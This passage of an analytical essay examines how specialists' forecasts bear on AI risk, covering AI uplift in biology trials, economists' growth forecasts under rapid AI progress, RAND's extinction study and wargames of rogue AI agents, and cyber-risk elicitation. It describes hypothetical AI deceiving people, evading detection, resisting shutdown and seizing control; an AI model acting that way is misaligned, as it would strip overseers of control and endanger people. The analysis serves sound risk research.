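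The comparison is only suggestive because the panels and questions differed. Superforecasters made up 39% of the second panel, while generalists made up 32% of the first. The second panel could also count an outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage but fewer deaths. This makes the results slightly harder to explain, since a broader definition should give a higher probability.

Some of the second panel may not have known about o3's result, or may have known and failed to adjust their estimates. Some may have expected the AI companies' filters to work, since the first panel had said that strong safeguards would remove most of the extra risk. Or the second panel may have been right to stay at 0.3% because the test score had turned out to mean less than the first panel assumed.

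The last of these would be the most troubling for anyone who asks specialists conditional questions. Someone who expects AI to match top virologists after 2030 may imagine an AI of the 2030s, which is also good at many other things. o3 passed the test in 2025 without many of those other abilities. It met the premise exactly, but it may not have been the kind of AI the experts had in mind when they said 1.5%. This could happen even with a premise that named a specific test, score and three-month period. A description such as "misaligned and highly capable" leaves each specialist to imagine far more of the details.

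### Newer models

By late 2026 the models in the trial were well out of date. Four new leading models came out while it was running, according to the researcher's post for METR. After learning the results, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These forecasts are very cautious and may prove to be an overcorrection.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans give the main reason to think so in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI that SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published in November 2026. People had disagreed about why the AI group did no better. Some thought the results confirmed that laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody can get from a chatbot, and others thought the models weren't good enough yet. Rodriguez and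 colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on planning that participants did entirely on a computer. In one task, roughly half of the participants who got as far as requesting materials were working from a plan that could not have succeeded, however good they were at lab work.

The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the most damaging mistakes and gave better answers to badly worded questions. The researchers conclude that a future trial could find more uplift. This remains a prediction, as no repeat of the laboratory trial appears to have reported results yet. Biologists who took the 2025 result as proof that hands-on skill was the main obstacle may have been right for the wrong reason, and could be proved wrong as models improve.

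Tests carried out on a computer ("in silico") already show a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code with or without AI. After adjustment for differences among participants and questions, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so AI made the odds of a correct answer about four times as high. One set of long written questions on virology showed no benefit. Even with AI, the novices got most questions wrong, so a large improvement on a computer is compatible with a small one in a laboratory, where a single bad decision can waste weeks of work.

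The participants' opinions show how hard it is to judge AI's benefit without trying it. Hong and colleagues report that, during the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial may also misrepresent AI's effect outside the laboratory. Participants received equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one complete project. But they had only eight weeks, and many may not have learned to use the AI well. According to the METR post, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

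### The attacker is still a person

In all of these studies, a person causes the epidemic. The AI answers questions, and the person decides whether to ask them and what to do with the answers. The same is true of the lone-attacker estimates in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which came partly from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped run.

Some of the evidence would still be useful if the attacker were an AI that needed people to do its laboratory work, because the trial shows how badly inexperienced helpers can perform even when AI is available. But the participants had to work out for themselves what to ask, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. An AI with its own plan could give the instructions, require photographs at every stage and recruit trained staff instead of undergraduates, so the 5.2% success rate is weak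 evidence of how such a project would go.

The forecasts of epidemics are even harder to transfer. The forecasters relied on some view of how many people would want to cause an epidemic, or would cause one by accident, when they raised the risk by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra 1% of novices who could do the work. A biologist asked about a misaligned AI would instead need a view of how often such an AI would want to cause an epidemic, and neither panel answered questions about that.

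## What did economists predict when told to assume very rapid AI progress?

In the biology studies, people used AI to help with one kind of work. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists about a much bigger change in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists predicted what would happen to growth, jobs and wealth in the United States if AI could do most kinds of work better than people by 2030. No economy has ever contained such systems, so the economists had no precedent to go on, just as a scholar of coups would have none if told to assume an AI plotter.

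The AI in this premise is very capable but not misaligned. It writes prize-winning novels, manages companies and fixes plumbing for the people who own or hire it. The survey therefore shows how social scientists handle a detailed premise far outside their data, but it can't show how well economists would judge the damage from a hostile AI.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. The final sample had 69 economists, most of whom study AI or economic growth, along with 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030:

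- **Slow progress:** AI is a useful assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can handle almost any freelance programming job of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and bookkeeper. It runs businesses as well as a very good chief executive and finishes years of research in months or days. Robots do housework faster than most people.

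AI counted as having an ability only if it was as reliable as a human professional and cost no more. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption. Regulation, social norms or the difficulty of reorganising a business might stop people from using what AI could do. The economists had to judge how much of it the economy would use, which is an economic question.

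On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. AI has advanced a lot since then, so these probabilities are out of date, but the forecasts that assume a scenario don't depend on them.

### Growth, jobs and wealth in 2050

The table compares each group's median forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress with its overall forecasts, which take every scenario into account. Growth is the annual average for 2045 to 2049. Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

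| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid | Wealth of top tenth, overall | Wealth of top tenth, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

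Growth averaged 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025, when labor force participation was 62.6%. The richest tenth of households held 71.2% of the country's wealth in 2023. The economists therefore expected rapid AI progress to make a real difference. An extra percentage point of growth compounds over time, and Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy of 2050 would be 25% larger under rapid progress than in the overall forecast.

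They also note that all three economists' figures have historical parallels. The US economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. Labor force participation was low before women entered the workforce in large numbers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, the richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in 1939.

The parallels are fairly loose, so we may not learn much from them about how the forecast economy would work. The population grew faster after the war than it does now, so the same economic growth would mean a larger gain per person today. Labor force participation was low in the 1950s because many women did unpaid work at home, whereas in the forecast it falls partly because AI has taken people's jobs.

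Every group's median was far below the 30% annual growth that is possible in some models of advanced AI. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in less than three.

Some forecasts were much more dramatic than the medians. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10% in the late 2040s under rapid progress. Among the 66 economists, 16 expected rapid progress to bring growth of 5% or more by 2030. Those 16 had a median forecast of 46.6% for participation in 2050, against 58% for the other 50. The 55% in the table may be a figure that hardly anyone in either group of economists had in mind.

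A few respondents also added a catastrophe that the scenario didn't mention. The survey's instructions were to enter −100% if they thought economic activity would cease, and one economist did so for the bottom tenth of outcomes. Such answers barely change the median, although they matter most for estimating existential risk.

The economists' medians also depend on how Karger and colleagues weighted the sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced economists and those in North America. Without the weights, the medians under rapid progress would have been 4.0% for growth and 58% for participation.

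### Jobs that barely moved

The forecasts for particular occupations are harder to reconcile with the assumption of rapid progress. Each respondent ranked ten groups of occupations by how much employment in them would grow or shrink between 2025 and 2030, once with no scenario and once assuming rapid progress. Economists expected care workers to do well and clerks to do badly, and assuming rapid progress hardly changed the order. The samples were small, so the survey could have missed a moderate change.

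A mismatch in dates may also explain part of this result. The rankings covered the period up to the beginning of 2030, but the scenarios described AI at the end of that year. A careful reader could have assumed that the most impressive systems would arrive after the period ended. The same mismatch affects the 2030 forecasts of growth and participation.

Under rapid progress, the median economist still expected about 20% of the labour force to work in information, finance and professional services in 2050, almost exactly the share in 2025. Slow adoption can't explain this, because employers would have had about twenty years to use the technology by then. Perhaps the economists thought that people would move into new office jobs, or that customers would insist on dealing with humans. Otherwise, it is surprising that they expected so little change in a world where AI outperforms every paralegal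 and bookkeeper.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about economics?

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts of how much AI would add to growth. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters differ mainly because they expect AI's capabilities to improve at different rates, and much less because they disagree about how quickly businesses would adopt AI or how well it could replace human work.

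If he is right, telling everyone to assume the same AI should remove most of the disagreement. That would support dividing a chain of estimates among disciplines, because AI researchers could settle what the AI can do and the economists would then roughly agree on the rest. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts (how widely they are spread) into four parts.

They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% or 2.4%. Each also has some uncertainty about growth within each scenario. The calculation goes as follows:

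1. **Pool the forecasts.** The average probability of rapid progress is 25%. Forecaster A counts four times as much as B in the rapid scenario, having thought it four times as likely, so pooled growth there is 7.6%. In the other scenario it is 2.24%, and the overall average is 3.58%.
2. **Isolate disagreement about which scenario will happen.** Give both forecasters the pooled growth figures but let them keep their own probabilities. A's forecast becomes 4.38% and B's 2.78%. Each is 0.80 points from the average, and squaring that gives a variance of about 0.65.
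3. **Isolate disagreement about growth within a scenario.** The variance between A's and B's expected growth is 0.64 in the rapid scenario and 0.04 in the other. Weighting these by 25% and 75% gives about 0.19.
4. **Compare them with the total.** The total variance, including each forecaster's own uncertainty, is about 6.05. Disagreement about the scenario makes up 11% of it and disagreement about growth within a scenario 3%.

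These two imaginary forecasters fit Cunningham's description, but the real economists did not.

| Source of variance | Imaginary forecasters | Economists, growth in 2030 | Economists, growth in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
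| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty. Economists also disagreed with one another about growth in 2030 even when they assumed the same scenario, and this accounted for 16.1% of the total variance. Disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3%. For participation in 2050, disagreement about a scenario's effects accounted for 39.7%.

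The 0.3% needs careful reading, though. This part of the variance equals

(difference in pooled growth between the scenarios)² × variance of the probabilities people give to rapid progress

The published figures imply that the economists' pooled growth forecast for 2030 was only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise. Because the difference was so small, they could disagree widely about whether rapid progress would happen and still give similar growth forecasts. If the difference had been ten points, the same disagreement about probabilities would have produced a hundred times as much variance in their forecasts. The 0.3% therefore partly reflects the economists' shared belief that even rapid progress wouldn't change growth much.

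Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent the most extreme views about AI. They also acknowledge that some respondents may have read the same scenario differently, in which case some of the apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI, as with the weighted averages of takeover risk. They doubt that this explains much of the disagreement, because the written explanations suggest that most people who departed from the description did so in the same direction, towards better software and slower robots.

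The method also combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so any disagreement about which of the two will happen counts as disagreement about effects. This probably matters little, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios in 2030 were close, at 2.0% and 2.6%. Even if economists' views had been spread evenly from certainty of slow progress to certainty of moderate progress, this would explain only about one of the 16.1 percentage points.

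### Answers that could not all be true

For this analysis, Karger and colleagues also had to check whether each person's forecasts were consistent. An overall forecast is a mixture of the forecasts for the separate scenarios, so it can't be much more certain than they are. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and their growth forecast for that scenario has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 3 points. The rapid scenario then contributes at least 0.4 × 3², or 3.6, to the overall variance. If the economist's overall forecast has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, its variance is 2.25, so the other scenarios would have to contribute a negative variance, which is impossible.

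Karger and colleagues report that 11% to 21% of the economists' answers failed this check, depending on the question and the year, although the range in their detailed table is 5.7% to 15.6%. They left these answers out of the variance analysis. Before that, they had asked the experts to review forecasts that looked inconsistent and had removed some that still looked inconsistent.

Some of the failures may come from the analysis. Each person gave only a middle forecast, a low one with a 10% chance that the outcome would fall below it, and a high one with a 10% chance that the outcome would exceed it. For growth, the researchers fitted a symmetrical bell curve to these three points. Someone who expected modest growth but saw a small chance of collapse would have a lopsided distribution, and could fail the check even if their beliefs were consistent. Still, economists are unusually comfortable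 with numbers and were answering questions about their own field, so a political scientist with less practice might find it harder to keep conditional and overall estimates consistent.

### Habit or knowledge?

The economists' caution could be a failure of imagination. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too much on the historical data the survey prominently displayed. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Ben Casselman of the *New York Times*, who wrote that economists had often discussed AI with "skepticism bordering on dismissiveness". Economists with that habit might accept the premise of very rapid AI progress but adjust the usual growth rate only slightly.

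But economists also know something about how slowly new technologies spread, and they had been told that the scenarios didn't include adoption. Delays in adoption were the most common reason they gave for expecting modest growth. One wrote that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. Others mentioned shortages of power, chips and data centres. On this view, even an AI that could do nearly everything might not be widely used for years, because it would first need permits, power stations and customers. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 under rapid progress, and with 62% in 2050.

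Some of the economists' arguments are stronger than others when rapid AI progress is assumed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that several economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy had ever sustained it. That is weak evidence here, since no developed economy has had such AI. The comparison with electricity is stronger because it explains why growth might be delayed. Electric motors could make factories much more productive only after people redesigned them. But an AI that could run a company as well as a very good chief executive might do much of that redesigning faster.

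Slow adoption explains the forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. If AI spread at the pace of earlier technologies, it might be adding a lot to growth by the late 2040s. It might also spread faster and produce a boom in the 2030s that had faded by 2045, as one economist suggested. The survey asked about growth only in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, so its forecasts would not show that boom. If there were no earlier boom and the median forecast of 3.5% were right, something besides delay would have to hold growth down, such as weak demand or work that people still had to do.

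Researchers could test whether economists predict growth close to past rates out of habit by showing the historical charts to a random half of respondents. If the other half predicted much faster growth, the charts were lowering forecasts. Researchers could also ask economists to assume that businesses had already adopted the AI for most of their work. Economists who had been cautious because they expected slow adoption should then raise their forecasts sharply. Any who barely changed their forecasts would need another reason for expecting ordinary growth.

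Events will also provide evidence about how well economists can predict AI's spread. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the gap between published growth forecasts, which range from 0.1 to 30 extra percentage points a year, to three assumptions whose predictions people can already test. If AI reached the level of the rapid scenario and businesses still used it for only about a quarter of working hours, the economists' knowledge of adoption would have helped them forecast well. If use spread much faster and growth rose sharply, they would have relied too heavily on the past. Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts of the leading AI company's annual revenue at the end of 2026. Revenue is only a rough guide to adoption, but economists who greatly underestimated it would have a weaker claim to know how quickly AI spreads.

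## What did security analysts do when told to assume a hostile or uncontrolled AI?

The AI in the economists' scenarios worked for whoever owned or hired it. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, have studied hostile and uncontrolled AI. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, examines whether an AI that set out to kill every human could do it. RAND has also run exercises in which officials and analysts had to respond to AI agents that nobody controlled.

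### Could an AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the extinction study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis.

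The team counted only the death of every human as extinction, so the collapse of civilisation would not have qualified. They assessed whether an AI could cause extinction but not whether it would try, which is the question about attackers that specialists are least equipped to answer. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions on its three cases.

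| Case | Main obstacle for the AI | RAND's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would leave survivors | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves | Extinction can't be ruled out |
| Geoengineering | Secret manufacturing on an industrial scale | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

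The conclusion about nuclear weapons rests mostly on physical limits. Vermeer writes that the world's 12,000 or so warheads could not irradiate all its farmland, and that the fires they started would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Those limits are the same whoever launches the weapons. The conclusion about pathogens is less secure because it depends on what happens after most people have died. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would therefore have to find the survivors while the people who ran its power stations were dying too.

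Geoengineering here means deliberately heating the planet. According to Vermeer, carbon dioxide would not be enough, but a few hundred million tonnes of much more potent greenhouse gases would be. That is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year. The report calls this case "a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

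- the objective of killing everyone
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers.

Vermeer calls every scenario immensely challenging and says an AI that didn't meet all four requirements would fail. But he also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met them, perhaps by accident. Robots matter a great deal to the second and fourth requirements. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) discusses how governments should prepare for robotics and advanced AI developing together.

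Three cases could not confirm the hypothesis because other scenarios remained unexamined, though a single convincing scenario would refute it. The list of requirements is more useful to someone estimating a chain of probabilities, because the chance of extinction can't exceed the chance that an AI meets any one requirement. If an AI can't cause extinction without being able to run its own power supply, and an engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that any AI will have that ability by 2040, then the chance of extinction from AI by 2040 is at most 2%. This limit holds only if the requirement is necessary, which RAND's critics doubt.

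### An AI that has already won

A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns about threats to humanity, published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its first main objection is that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate, so the study amounts to three people guessing the plans of something much cleverer than they are. Its second is that conquerors usually begin by breaking a population's ability to resist rather than by killing everybody. Once an AI controlled the world, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

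The second objection is the stronger one. An AI that already governed would have nobody to hide from, it could order chemical plants to be built openly, and it could spend decades replacing its human maintainers with robots. Most of the obstacles that RAND identified would then be much smaller. In terms of the product rule, the chance of extinction is

P(control) × P(extinction|control) + P(no control) × P(extinction|no control)

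and RAND's analysis is mainly about the last of these four probabilities. Suppose it is 0.1%, while an AI has a 10% chance of gaining control and a 30% chance of causing extinction if it does. The total is about 3.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the route through control. If the chance of gaining control is only 0.1%, the total falls to about 0.13%, and the direct route that RAND studied accounts for three-quarters of it. These numbers are invented, but they explain how someone could accept everything RAND found and still be far more worried than Vermeer.

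Much therefore depends on how easily an AI could take control, and the reply offers little evidence on this. Its main example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and was followed by the Dutch surrender. However, the bombs fell on the fifth day of an invasion, when German troops were already deep inside the country. The Blitz killed more than 40,000 British civilians, over six times the Rotterdam toll as a share of population, but Britain fought on, largely because the German army could not cross the Channel. The comparison suggests that an attacker needs a way to occupy territory as well as frighten people, which for an AI would mean using robots or human collaborators.

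People also surrender because they expect to survive. If they thought an AI meant to kill them all, they would have less reason to surrender, though the AI might be able to hide its intentions. A historian of occupations could say a lot about when populations submit, but would be as unsure as anyone about whether they would submit to an AI.

A commenter on the reply objected that it had changed the question, since RAND deliberately studied only ways of killing everyone, and said that a critic should name a strategy RAND had missed. This is a fair defence of the study, but it doesn't help readers who want to use the study to answer the wider question of whether AI could cause extinction. The Observatory concedes that calculation can do little to prove or disprove a takeover scenario and that people end up relying on whether they find it plausible.

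### A cyberattack with no known author

RAND's exercises begin at an earlier stage, when people can still respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The 50 participants were 17 current or former US government principals or staff and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. Each run took two hours and required no preparation.

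In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has turned vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure against their users, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through the world's digital systems and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

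The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. It would be hard to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

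They looked for measures that would help in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also asked for better ways of identifying an attacker. In a real crisis, though, the president might have to act before anyone was certain, and would then need a probability. Suppose confronting China when an AI is to blame does nine units of harm, and cooperating with China when China is to blame does three. If p is the probability that China did it, confrontation is the better choice only when

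3 × p > 9 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above 75%. An official would not need to know whether p was 20% or 40%, since both lead to the same decision, but couldn't avoid forming some view of it.

Once the players knew that an AI was responsible, they asked for an analysis of its motives and psychology so they could judge its goals and try to communicate with it. Governments can ask for a profile of a foreign leader because somebody has studied that leader for years. The officials in the room would not have known whom to ask about an AI agent that had never communicated. Some players suggested capturing a copy and testing it, which AI researchers might be able to do, but nobody could predict the results from experience with human adversaries.

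The players knew far more about the systems they might have to protect or shut down than about how to attack the agents. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. They also wanted communications that the agents could not have compromised, and a way to switch off selected machines without disabling the whole country. They knew that companies own most of these systems and that many robots come from abroad. Their suggestions for attacking the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

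### Today's world with one change

Smith and colleagues set the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and told participants to assume that technology and geopolitics would not have changed much, which in effect placed the AI in today's world. This setup suits an exercise meant to find gaps in present defences, and officials need only a few minutes' briefing because they already know that world. It is much less suitable for estimating a chain of probabilities, because the players could ignore whatever failures had allowed the agents to appear.

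The world already differs from the one the players assumed. Officials playing the same scenario now could compare it with the AI incidents of 2026 and might suspect an AI sooner.

### When people are still behind the attack

RAND has used the same format for crises that begin with human error or misuse. In *Infinite Potential*, a later report in the series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a scenario called Viral Uplift ten times with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

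Their advice depended partly on whether AI is "a force multiplier or a game changer" for biological threats, which is a question about how much it helps an attacker. If AI raises an attacker's chance of success by a third, officials might strengthen existing controls, but if it raises the chance a hundredfold, they might want to restrict the models themselves. The participants debated that choice too. Laboratory trials can at least begin to measure the effect, because their subjects resemble some of the people in the scenario, but the Robot Insurgency players had no comparable experiment to ask for.

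European officials had similar difficulties when the attackers were ordinary criminals. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which groups of 15 to 20 senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a scenario where criminals exploit a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the officials debated whether they faced a national crisis, which took time they could have used to respond. They also had no independent way to test the model, so they had to rely on its developer's account of the risk.

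### Are lists and verdicts enough?

The extinction study assessed whether extinction was feasible and what it would require. The exercises produced lists of unanswered questions, missing capabilities and plans that governments ought to write. None of this work estimated the probability of takeover or extinction.

Smith and colleagues designed their exercises to find gaps in preparation, and Vermeer's team doubted from the start that numerical forecasts of extinction help anyone make policy, so neither group tried to estimate probabilities. The exercises couldn't have produced a meaningful probability anyway. The attack happened in all four runs because the designers wrote it into the scenario. Four runs were also too few to estimate the government's chance of winning. If a referee had declared it the winner in three of them, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would have run from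 about 19% to 99%. Even a thousand runs would mainly have reflected the referee's assumptions about how capable the AI was.

Still, a feasibility judgment can't replace a probability in a chain of estimates. "We can't rule it out" is compatible with one chance in ten and with one in ten million. Two analysts could both call extinction immensely difficult without realizing that their probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand. And no one can score such a statement afterwards, the way Tetlock scored his political experts.

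This problem affects Vermeer's argument against halting AI development, which is that people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The strength of that argument depends on how large the risk is. A reader who puts it at 10% and one who puts it at 0.001% could both accept RAND's findings and draw opposite conclusions about a halt. His other recommendations depend much less on a precise estimate. Fewer nuclear weapons, tighter control of potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance would also protect people from human attackers and accidents, so they may be worth having even if the risk from AI is tiny.

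A feasibility judgment can sometimes justify a probability very close to zero. In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to consider whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Using well-understood physics, his colleagues calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the fire would go out. In RAND's extinction study, the judgment about nuclear weapons comes closest to this. The study's judgments about the other two cases depend on what an AI could hide, whom it could persuade and how long it could keep itself running, which can't be calculated in the same way.

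For those cases, a security analyst may be most useful in listing requirements, because other people can check progress on each one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly lists skills that AI would have to improve greatly before humanity could lose control of it. It would need to plan independently over long periods, hide its actions from its overseers, get into systems that matter in the physical world and stop people from switching it off. AI researchers can test for several of these skills. The analyst would still have contributed knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as that an attacker needs human maintainers or a chemical industry.

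### Security specialists who gave numbers

Security specialists will give probabilities when asked. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people between late April and mid-July 2026. Most were current or former US officials, with a median of ten years in government. The median respondent gave a 33% probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so people in the same profession disagreed widely.

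They were much less worried about mass death. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a summary of the survey, defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people. Only 40% of respondents put the probability of AI causing one by 2050 at 5% or more, so the median was below 5%.

The survey didn't ask how likely a catastrophe would be if AI did escape human control, but the two medians put a limit on the answer. If someone gives loss of control a 33% chance by 2036 and catastrophe less than a 5% chance by 2050, then

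P(catastrophe|loss of control) < 5% ÷ 33%

or about 15%. The medians may belong to different people, so perhaps few respondents would recognise this figure as their own. Anyone who did hold both views must expect most losses of control to fall well short of a catastrophe, at least until 2050. They may have been thinking of rogue agents that steal money or computing power, which would be a long way from the permanent disempowerment of humanity in Carlsmith's chain.

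These estimates don't show what domain specialists would say if told to assume a misaligned AI. Respondents gave overall probabilities, which include their own views on how AI will develop. More than 93% of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the sample was not made up of scholars of coups or terrorism who know nothing about AI and would have to take the premise on trust.

One question came close to a conditional estimate. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how confident respondents were that operators could detect an AI agent exceeding its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. None were highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The most common answer, from 48%, was that it "depends entirely on implementation". That is a reasonable answer when the agent's ability, its operators and their safeguards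 are all unknown, and a respondent who was told all three might have given a number.

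## Can better-designed questions make the estimates usable?

The officials who said the outcome "depends entirely on implementation" needed to know more about the AI and its surroundings. Researchers at SaferAI, which studies how to measure and manage AI risk, have developed a way to give experts some of that information. They describe an AI by the tasks it can complete, which is much clearer than calling it "highly capable".

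### Describing the AI by what it can do

This is the method that Murray and colleagues apply to cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking small companies with ransomware.
2. Break it into the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of completing each step of an attack, and the damage.
3. Estimate each of these without AI, using historical data.
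4. Match each one to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems, and rank the tasks by difficulty.
5. Pick about five tasks, from easy to hard. For each one, ask experts what the value would be if that were the hardest task the attackers' AI could do.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many times over.

In the fifth step, the "hardest" task is one that the AI completes more than 90% of the time, while usually failing at anything harder. The researchers also encourage the experts to consider what else such an AI could probably do.

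In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this on a single step, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware against a large company. They told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. The benchmark was Cybench, a collection of puzzles from hacking contests, and they ranked the puzzles by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve each one.

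The researchers invited 20 experts, and nine took part, in two groups, in a two-hour online workshop. Two left halfway through, and the researchers discarded the answers of two others who had misunderstood the question. The results for the three hardest puzzles therefore come from only five people. The table shows the estimates they gave after discussion.

| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B |
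|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought real attacks are much messier than puzzles. For the hardest puzzle, the five answers averaged 58%, but none was within ten points of that.

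Everyone had the same description of the AI, so the groups must have disagreed about how much its puzzle-solving would help in a real attack. Discussion may have made the members of each group seem to agree more than they did. Before they talked, Group A's estimates for the four-hour puzzle ranged from 40% to 60%.

The experts also wanted to know how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or only once. The researchers acknowledge that the panel was small and had only about 15 minutes per puzzle. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

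*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that covered a whole ransomware scenario. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten values at five levels of AI capability, then made all 50 estimates again after a discussion.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while damage has no upper limit. But the number of attempts is also the one quantity for which nobody has a starting figure when the attacker is an AI. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

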